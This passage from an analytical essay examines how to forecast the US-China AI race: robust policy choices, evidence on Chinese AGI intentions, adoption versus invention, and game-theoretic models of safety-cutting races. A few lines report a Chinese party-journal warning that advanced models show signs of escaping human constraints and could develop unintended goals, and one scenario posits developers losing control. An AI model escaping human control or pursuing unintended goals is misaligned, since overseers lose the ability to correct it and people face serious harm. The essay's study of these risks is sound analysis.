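Someone following the cautious rule from the earlier example can choose sensibly across both bets by looking ahead. The lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B, so they would refuse each bet if they considered it alone. But accepting Bet A makes Bet B worth taking, because the two together guarantee $5. Refusing both yields nothing, so someone who looks ahead accepts Bet A and then Bet B. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) lists his original account of a rule of this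 kind among the paper's errors.

Elga's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against judging decisions one at a time than as a proof that every forecaster needs an exact number. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting one program because it would be worthwhile only if the rival is ahead, and another because it would be worthwhile only if the rival is behind, even though the two together would be worthwhile in either case.

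Even if Elga is right that a rational person should have exact probabilities, governments still need robust policies. He accepts that two rational people might assign different exact probabilities given the same evidence. If one minister in a cabinet says 10 percent and another says 80, the cabinet has no single probability to use, but it still has to act.

### Whether probabilities come back in

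Critics can also say that choosing which futures to consider implicitly assigns probabilities to them. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including one can reverse the decision. Suppose an official adds a fourth state to the table, in which developers lose control of the newest models. In that state, racing is worth 0, holding pace 40 and the agreement 60. Maximin, which favored racing, now favors the agreement, just because the official judged loss of control likely enough to include.

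Counting futures has the same problem. Racing is the best policy in one of the original three states. If an analyst divides "secretly ahead" into "slightly ahead" and "far ahead", and racing is best in both, it becomes the best policy in two states out of four, though nothing has changed in the world. If a policy "succeeds in 90 percent of futures", that percentage can be read as its chance of success only if all the futures are equally likely.

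Lempert and colleagues partly answer this by counting a future as plausible if available information can't refute it, which is a weaker judgment than assigning it a probability. They would rather include some impossible futures than miss an important one, because analysts can examine a future more closely, and remove it, if the decision turns out to depend on it. Under maximin, a single far-fetched future could still determine the choice until somebody removes it. But analysts using robust decision making can show officials where each policy fails and let them judge whether those failures are likely enough to matter, instead of picking a policy by its worst case.

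This brings probabilities back into the analysis, which the method allows. The method's developers suggest using them late, when only a few important unknowns remain, and asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. The 58 percent threshold for racing is a test of this kind, because officials can judge whether the chance of a secret lead is anywhere near 58 percent without agreeing on a figure.

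### The cost of hedging against everything

A policy that protects against every possible rival can be worse than one based on a good guess. The standby preparations in the earlier example reduced the government's score by 5 points. Six such preparations would reduce it by 30, and if the rival were far behind, the government would end up with 60 points, no better than if it had raced. A company can prepare for even fewer dangers, because any money and researchers it devotes to unlikely ones are not available for its main work.

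A policy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, even if its results aren't good in every future. It can leave some dangers uncovered, as long as officials know which ones they are accepting. They should give priority to hedges that help in several possible states of the race. Better security against theft, for example, protects a lead if the rival is behind and makes a theft less likely to give the rival the lead if the two are level. Spare computing power is useful mainly if the government has to speed up, so it needs a stronger justification.

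Some decision-makers will reasonably reject robustness. Lempert and colleagues note that entrepreneurs hoping for great wealth, or leaders who believe their nation has suffered great wrongs, may care more about a few futures with huge gains than about many in which they merely keep what they have. A government content with its position has good reason to hedge, but it can't assume its rival will do the same. A rival that sees AI as its one chance to overturn the existing order might race even when the odds are poor.

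## What a rival intends to build and how it will use it

A rival that would race even at poor odds is more dangerous than one that mainly wants cheap AI in its factories, but the two could own identical sets of chips. By Cunningham's figures, DeepSeek could in principle use the 160,000 Huawei chips it plans to install to repeat Kimi K3's main training run about every 15 days, or it could use them all year to answer users' questions. An analyst therefore also has to judge what the owner of the chips wants.

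### Adoption or AGI

Many specialists think China's government mainly wants AI to spread through the economy. Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a US House committee in April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" but to speed up many industries and services. Chan argued that Chinese developers as a group focus on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The robot maker Unitree, for example, says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

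The strongest evidence for this view is the AI Plus program of August 2025. China's cabinet, the State Council, set the program's targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include phones, computers and cars, so China could get a long way toward these targets by selling new phones, without changing its factories much. The program also supports new model architectures and very large computing clusters, which a government seeking AGI would want too.

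In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) interprets the same program as part of a state drive toward AGI, which he traces to a 2017 national plan that included research on general AI. In 2018, Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In Johnson's account, China also pursues adoption, which brings growth and political legitimacy. Advanced research brings independence from foreign technology, and research and adoption support each other.

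Johnson shows that parts of the Chinese state have paid for AGI research for years. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* supports this with scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, many on technologies that could lead to AGI. But the funding and computing power were often modest. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate based on evidence from early 2025, the industry ministry listed AGI as a focus of one funding round, alongside the metaverse, and the projects aimed for data centers with just 1,024 chips. Johnson has to infer the AGI goal in AI Plus from its support for agents and foundation models, because the program's targets measure adoption.

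Part of the dispute is over the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or AI that is useful for many tasks. China's top leaders used it in 2023, and an article in the Party's main newspaper soon explained it in the second, more modest sense. The term appeared again in March 2026 in the national plan for 2026 to 2030, which calls for "exploring pathways" toward 通用人工智能. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) argues that the wording is deliberately cautious, since it implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

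However, the modest reading is harder to defend for the 2026 plan than for the 2023 statement. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, so the other term probably does mean AGI. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" means believing that AGI is likely within years and worth enormous investment.

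In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further than the plan had. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not intend, and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), but he also said that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

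The essay shows that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but it doesn't show what they want to do about it. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion might try to start one before anyone else does or try to prevent one. Qing recommends keeping AI under human control and making full use of it in the real economy, without calling for a sprint or a pause.

### What the companies want

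Chinese companies are more open about seeking AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's chief executive called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also names AGI as the ultimate goal, but for a commercial reason. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

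The speakers may have tailored these statements to their audiences. Z.ai's chief executive described a route to AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Even Liang's leaked private remarks are less revealing than they seem, because he was speaking to investors, whom he had reason to impress. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute nevertheless told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. Chorzempa, who admits to being an outlier, thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety.

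Whether China tries to build AGI may depend more on its companies' aims than on the state's, since several companies are already trying. The state has more influence over who may use the result and over the scale of the attempt, through chips, electricity and money. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat "China wants AGI" as a single claim. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, could want it badly while the officials who approve new data centers care more about factories.

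### Three hypotheses and five pieces of evidence

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, devised a method for disputes of this kind called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts often pick the most likely explanation and then look for evidence that supports it. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) recommends comparing all the explanations at once:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, including unpopular ones.
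2. List the evidence, including expected things that have not happened.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis. Take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each column.
4. Set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Try to disprove hypotheses. The most likely one is the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in favor.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or deceptive.
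7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and name future events that would change the result.

Heuer illustrates the fourth step with a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but helps little in deciding which illness it is.

One hypothesis about China is "adoption first", in which the state wants AI used throughout the economy and is content to follow the frontier. In "AGI first", the state wants to build the most advanced general systems before anyone else and treats adoption as secondary. In "both", which is close to Johnson's view, the state gives the two similar weight.

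| Evidence | Adoption first | Both | AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus sets targets for adoption | Fits | Fits | Fits: adoption pays for research |
| The 2026 plan calls for "exploring" AGI | Fits: a cheap side bet | Fits | Fits: cautious wording avoids alarm |
| Company leaders say they want AGI | Fits: companies are not the state | Fits | Fits |
| The *Qiushi* essay warns of an intelligence explosion | Fits: leaders fear losing control | Fits | Fits: leaders take AGI seriously |
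| Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

Four of the five items fit all three hypotheses, although both sides cite them with confidence. Only the import limits distinguish between the hypotheses. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have wanted as many H200s as it could get, even if that hurt its own chip industry, so the limits are evidence against that goal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a patient government might accept a delay to escape dependence on American suppliers, and Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad.

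Heuer's table records whether evidence fits, but not how well. Bayes' rule can add this. Suppose an analyst begins with one third for each hypothesis, and thinks the import limits were 60 percent likely under "adoption first", 50 percent under "both" and 25 percent under "AGI first". These numbers are invented. The probability of "AGI first" becomes:

0.25 / (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.25) ≈ 19%

"Adoption first" rises to 44 percent and "both" to 37. Now suppose that the AI Plus targets were 95, 90 and 60 percent likely under the same three hypotheses. This evidence lowers "AGI first" further, from 19 to 13 percent. An analyst who applied the fourth step too strictly would have discarded it because the table has "fits" in every column.

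### Experiments on the method

Intelligence agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years before anyone tested it properly. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence, 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on an American battleship. Participants gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they already favored. ACH reduced this bias, but only among participants with no experience in intelligence. The experiment did not measure whether ACH led people to the right answer.

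In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the accuracy of 50 British intelligence analysts. One group had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the other could use any method. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, using statistics on how common various traits were in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

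This may be partly because analysts don't carry out the whole method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined analysts' written work and found that people trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. They found mixed evidence that ACH reduced bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent.

A simple calculation helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. In the Chinese case, an analyst might give the three hypotheses probabilities of 60, 50 and 30 percent, which add up to 140. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 43, 36 and 21 percent, which a manager can then average with the adjusted figures of other analysts who worked separately.

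The experiments supplied exact statistics about the tribes. No one has such statistics for Chinese policy, so analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) might do better on vague questions than it did in the experiments. The ACH table is still a good way to find out that most of the evidence doesn't favor one hypothesis over another. But the experiments give no reason to trust a conclusion more because it came from an ACH table.

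### Mirror-imaging

When analysts try to predict what a foreign government will do, they often imagine what they would do themselves, a mistake called mirror-imaging. In May 1998, India surprised the United States by testing nuclear weapons, although the party that had just come to power had campaigned on a promise to consider adding them to India's arsenal. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, concluded that American officials had assumed India's new leaders would behave as the officials themselves would.

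Americans who study Chinese AI can make this mistake in two ways. They can assume that China must be racing to AGI because the leading American companies are. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders see AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. Analysts can also, as Qian warns, look for American ideas about AGI, fail to find them, and conclude that China isn't interested in it. Many American developers expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code for better AI. Chinese scientists more often argue that AI needs a body to become generally intelligent, so that it can act in the physical world and learn from the results. A Chinese laboratory that spends heavily on robots may therefore believe it is working on AGI.

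Chinese laboratories can also do what Americans call self-improvement without using the name. In February 2026, MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai says its system found over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and it presented the work in terms of the state's adoption targets. An analyst searching official documents for "recursive self-improvement" would have missed both. The language has since begun to change. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai now wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

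### Whether to judge by capability alone

Because intentions are hard to read, some planners prefer to ignore them and prepare for whatever a rival is able to do. Capabilities also change more slowly than intentions, since data centers take years to build and a leader can change plans quickly. Leaders also lie about their intentions. Bick and Potter note that Vladimir Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and told the German chancellor, days before invading Ukraine, that Russian troops would pull back. MiniMax's code also supports this approach, because it gave outsiders better evidence of what the company was doing than its reputation did.

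But a planner who considers only capability assumes that a rival will do everything it could do. Suppose China has a 40 percent chance of being able to overtake the best American models by 2028 if its government puts everything into the attempt. If there is a 15 percent chance that Beijing would make the attempt, the probability of both is 6 percent, and if that chance is 60 percent, it rises to 24 percent. A planner who ignores intentions would use 40 percent in either case. American forecasts of Soviet missiles went wrong in a similar way.

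Bick and Potter argue that analysts should take leaders' public statements more seriously than they have. In the 2010s, many analysts dismissed Chinese calls for self-reliance in chips because they assumed that China wouldn't accept the costs. China accepted them, and it was able to make advanced chips at home by settling for "good-enough" production. Bick and Potter say that leaders often state their long-term aims honestly and repeat them for years, but often deceive others about timing and means.

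By that test, China's wish to lead the world in AI is sincere. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming the main center of AI innovation by 2030, and it has repeated similar aims since. Its commitment to AGI is newer and more tentative. "AGI first" is therefore less likely than "adoption first" or "both", though there is little evidence on which of the latter two is right. Capability still matters, because it limits what a planner needs to worry about.

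### From a trained model to wide use

A rival's aims also determine which delays matter. A finished model has to be released, and then people and companies have to learn to use it. Release can take months, as it did with Mythos Preview. In China, a company also needs a license to offer a chatbot to the public. Baidu showed its ERNIE bot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it widely. Recorded Future notes that such rules slow public products but probably not frontier research.

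The delay between release and wide use is usually much longer. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and the flow of work around the new motors. AI has spread faster than electricity among individual users, but companies that want to reorganize their work around it face some of the same problems.

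A follower can therefore win in adoption while losing in invention. Suppose the leader finishes a model six months before the follower finishes an equal one. The leader waits three months to release it, and half of the leader's companies use such models five years later. The follower waits one month and needs only four years. Counting in months from the day the leader finished:

- leader: 3 + 60 = 63
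- follower: 6 + 1 + 48 = 55

The follower reaches wide use eight months earlier. A better model would have to be very much better to outweigh that.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case for paying more attention to adoption. Ding's statement to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. Ding argued that diffusion capacity has more influence on long-term growth. Analysts overestimated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because they looked at its scientific achievements and not at how slowly its economy adopted them.

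Ding found the same weakness in China by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into two groups:

| Average world rank (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

The United States and China ranked almost level in innovation but 20 places apart in diffusion. China also trailed on other measures of diffusion. In 2018, over 85 percent of American companies used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. The United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and China had 29.

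These numbers are now old, and part of Ding's statement is out of date. It repeated the view that Chinese language models were years behind, but the lag is now about six months. Since then, China has made AI adoption a national priority through AI Plus, perhaps because officials had noticed the same weakness. The policy's targets show what the government wants, but companies may not meet them. In 2025, Recorded Future judged that diffusion would very likely decide who benefits most from AI, but could not tell which country was ahead. The only measure it cited in China's favor was patents, which are better evidence of invention than of use.

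The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how adoption might also bring China closer to the frontier. Factories that use AI produce data that no one else has, which developers can use to improve their models even without the best chips. If this works well, a country pursuing adoption would also be improving its most advanced systems, so the distinction between "adoption first" and "AGI first" would matter less. The argument is more convincing for robots and industrial software than for mathematics or hacking, where factory data is of little use.

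Ding limited the argument to economic growth and said that being first may matter more for military power. It may also matter more for AI research itself. A laboratory that uses a new model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for the model to be released, licensed or adopted by cautious managers, so it keeps all of a six-month lead in training. This is why the dispute about China's aims matters in practice. A China that puts adoption first is a strong competitor even from behind if AI brings power mainly through the economy, but it runs a serious risk of falling too far behind to catch up if that power comes mainly from self-improvement inside a few laboratories.

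### What would settle the dispute

More speeches won't settle it, because Chinese leaders can praise both adoption and AGI at no cost. The most useful evidence would come from decisions in which they have to give up some of one to get more of the other:

| Decision | Adoption first | Both | AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a large new supply of chips | Mostly services for users and industry | Companies divide it between services and training | The state pools it for a few huge training runs |
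| What to do if AI Plus targets fall behind | Move chips and money to adoption | Accept delays in both | Let the targets slip |
| What to do with a model that leads the world | Release it widely | Release a weaker version | Keep it for research |

Chip allocation is the best test because it also addresses the main weakness in Chan's argument. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. While the shortage lasts, it is hard to tell whether a country doesn't want a giant training run or lacks the resources for one. If Huawei's output grows quickly and most of the new chips still go to customers, the priorities explanation becomes much stronger.

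Limits on the release of Chinese models would be harder to interpret. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that laboratory leaders had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models, while press reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions could protect a lead in a race to AGI, but they could also keep dangerous hacking tools away from criminals, which a government interested only in adoption would also want. A ban that also kept the models from Chinese companies would be better evidence for "AGI first", because it would sacrifice adoption at home.

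Chinese leaders may also be undecided. "Exploring pathways" may accurately describe a government that is waiting to see whether AGI is feasible and what it would cost. In that case, there is no secret plan for a spy to steal, and the leaders' intentions could change within months if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough or an American one pulled far ahead.

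## How rivals' beliefs about each other change the race

Beijing can respond to an American breakthrough only if it knows or suspects one has happened, and a mistaken suspicion can have the same effect. The United States began building an atomic bomb when it feared that Germany was ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

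An estimate of a rival's progress can change the race. If a government announces that its lead is two months instead of eight, its companies may cut safety testing to stay ahead, and the follower may spend more because catching up looks feasible. Competitors know this and choose what to reveal with it in mind. A forecaster therefore has to model competitors who are also uncertain about each other's progress.

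Game theorists model a race by specifying what each player wants, can do and can see. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Nobody has measured the parameters of these models for a real AI race, so the models can't predict what a company will do. They are more useful for finding out which kinds of information make a race safer or more dangerous.

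### Knowing how strong a rival is

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a team whose AI is safe is worth an amount in between, which is lower if the teams are bitter enemies.

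Take two teams so hostile that a rival's safe victory is worth 0 to them, and suppose that every capability from 0 to 2 is equally likely. Solving the model for this case gives:

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | For the leader, the size of its lead (at most 1) | 42% |

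Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that knows neither gains about half a percentage point in its chance of winning for each point of safety it gives up, which is slightly too little to justify the added risk. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When both teams' capabilities are public, the trailing team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. The leader can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows, so a team that is 0.3 ahead must accept a 70 percent risk of disaster to win.

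In their model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If k is a team's score, x − s, team 1 wins with probability:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A team that leads by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent if m is 10.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Teams compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because the leader is likely to win anyway, but they cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private. The table above is an exception, because the better team there is certain to win. They also find that a race is more dangerous if the eventual loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster,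 because each team then leaves some of the safety work to the other.

The danger of publishing accurate estimates of each competitor's progress in AI depends on how much a small lead is worth. Publishing them should make the race safer if AI brings power mainly through wide adoption, but it is riskier if that power comes mainly from AI that improves itself, especially while the competitors are close.

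### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

In these two models, teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, but real companies can. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development by either firm can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, but the danger is over once both have stopped.

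If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which the danger outweighs the extra profit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then want to stop too. If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime, while its rival's work can still cause a disaster. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the longest average delay that rules this out is:

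(λ − α + β) / (r × α) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15

Here λ is the rate of disaster, α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, and r is the interest rate. If these are yearly rates, the firms can take up to 15 years on average to notice a stop. The limit is this long partly because the assumed danger is so high, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. If λ were below α, the firms would keep going even if they could see everything.

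Distrust does more harm than delayed news. Each firm may think its rival could be a fanatic that will never stop. With the same rates and an average delay of two years, if each firm gives the other less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

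Faster news can also make matters worse. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3 percent:

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 months | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| 12 months | They always race forever |
| 6 months | It can pay to stop first |

When news about a rival takes 30 months to arrive, a firm that waits for proof that the rival has stopped runs a large risk of disaster in the meantime, so it may prefer to stop at the agreed moment. When news takes 12 months, waiting is less risky, so both firms wait and neither stops. At six months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon enough. Faster news can therefore keep firms from stopping, but only when they give each other roughly an 8 to 12 percent chance of being rational, so this is a weak argument against monitoring in general.

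### Capabilities hidden until release

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which a company that pauses can start again, and a dangerous model can still do harm while its developer pauses. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than AI development at full speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research. Each sees what its rival has built only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it.

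A firm that secretly races builds up a lead before its rival can respond. If a firm that prioritizes safety advances half as fast as one that races, and the rival takes a year to find out, the secret racer gains a head start equal to half a year of full-speed work. The rival will then race too, but the first firm keeps its head start.

An invented example shows when cheating pays. Let full-speed development raise a firm's own profit by 50 percent a year and cut its rival's by 25 percent, and let the firms discount future profit at 30 percent a year. Pacing forever is then worth 5.7 years of today's profit. If the disaster rate is 20 percent a year, cheating is worth 4 years of profit if the rival notices immediately and 8 if it never notices. For a lag of L years, cheating is worth:

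4 × e^(−0.125L) + 8 × (1 − e^(−0.125L))

This exceeds 5.7 once the lag is longer than about four and a half years. Other disaster rates give very different limits:

| Disaster rate per year when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | None: they race even with no lag |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

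Hidden progress therefore matters most at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, fear alone can restrain them. The 15 weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its release of a comparable model would be slightly too long at a disaster rate of 13 percent and acceptable at 15 percent. Companies' estimates of the danger differ by far more than two percentage points, so they may also disagree about whether to expect a rival to keep its word.

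Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by working inside a company. This works only if the evaluators can tell rivals what they find. METR was able to publish its estimate of Anthropic's speed, which is what a rival most needs to know, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. But evaluators can only make restraint possible, not guarantee it, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag in the model.

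### Warnings that give away progress

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may want to warn the public so that others can defend themselves. The warning also tells its rivals that it has built a model with that ability. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyzes this dilemma. (Jeffrey Ding, who studies the adoption of AI, is a different author.)

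In the model, one laboratory has proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Everyone believes the proof, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory is far advanced. Publishing brings a benefit b, because defenders repair the weakness, and a random loss between 0 and C. The rival then keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and one that isn't advanced loses K_L. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to protect.

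The rival wants to speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is advanced with a probability of at least u. Let q be the share of advanced laboratories among all those that find such a danger. For example:

- K_H = 2 and K_L = 1
- q = 0.6 and u = 0.4
- b = 1 and C = 5 (any C above 3 gives the same answer for the rival)

If the rival ignored warnings, advanced and other laboratories would publish equally often. A warning would then mean a 60 percent chance that its author was advanced, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, publishing would cost every laboratory at least as much as it gained, and no one would warn. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up some of the time. The probability is b/b†, where:

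b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

The rival therefore speeds up after 1/2.8, or about 36 percent, of warnings. An advanced laboratory publishes if its cost is below 1 − 2 × 0.357 = 0.286, and any other laboratory if its cost is below 1 − 0.357 = 0.643. The rival's belief that the author of a warning is advanced is then:

(0.6 × 0.286) / (0.6 × 0.286 + 0.4 × 0.643) = 0.4

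When its belief is exactly 0.4, the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, so it is willing to speed up 36 percent of the time. The belief is lower than 0.6 because advanced laboratories stay silent more often.

Now suppose a government rewards laboratories for publishing warnings, which raises b:

| Benefit of warning, b | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Rival speeds up after a warning | Rival's belief that the author is advanced |
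|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 13% | 36% | 40% |
| 1.4 | 8% | 18% | 50% | 40% |
| 2.8 | 16% | 36% | 100% | 40% |

A larger reward produces more warnings, and the rival speeds up after a larger share of them. When b rises by 40 percent, the rival speeds up almost twice as often overall. But the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays the same, so an analyst who judged the policy only by who was publishing would not notice that the race had sped up. The belief stays at exactly 40 percent because there is a single rival with a known threshold. Ding finds that the belief rises a little when thresholds are uncertain.

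Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident in this model, even though they sometimes speed up the rival, because a laboratory that would also suffer from an accident has no reason to publish a warning that makes one more likely. Large rewards can make warnings raise the risk instead. Laboratories may also warn too little. With b no larger than K_L, as in the first row, there is a second equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its rival to take any warning as proof of a big lead. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile, since laboratories without a lead have the most to gain by warning.

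A confidential channel to the defenders works better than a reward. If a laboratory can report privately for a benefit of 0.9 instead of 1, the rival speeds up after only 5 percent of public warnings, because advanced laboratories have another way to report. The share of advanced laboratories that report at all rises from 6 to 18 percent.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent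 chance of being the last.

The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time under a 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. It supported neither hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

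The clearest effect was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent, which would reduce a 50 percent chance to 43 percent. This effect was barely significant by the usual standard in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

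The researchers found these correlations after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The rules also made Unsafe attractive, since two Unsafe players each earned twice as much per round as two Safe ones. Participants could see each other's moves and progress, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when they can't see what their rivals are doing. Still, it gives forecasters some reason to ask whether a company believes its rivals are cutting corners, as well as whether it believes they are ahead.

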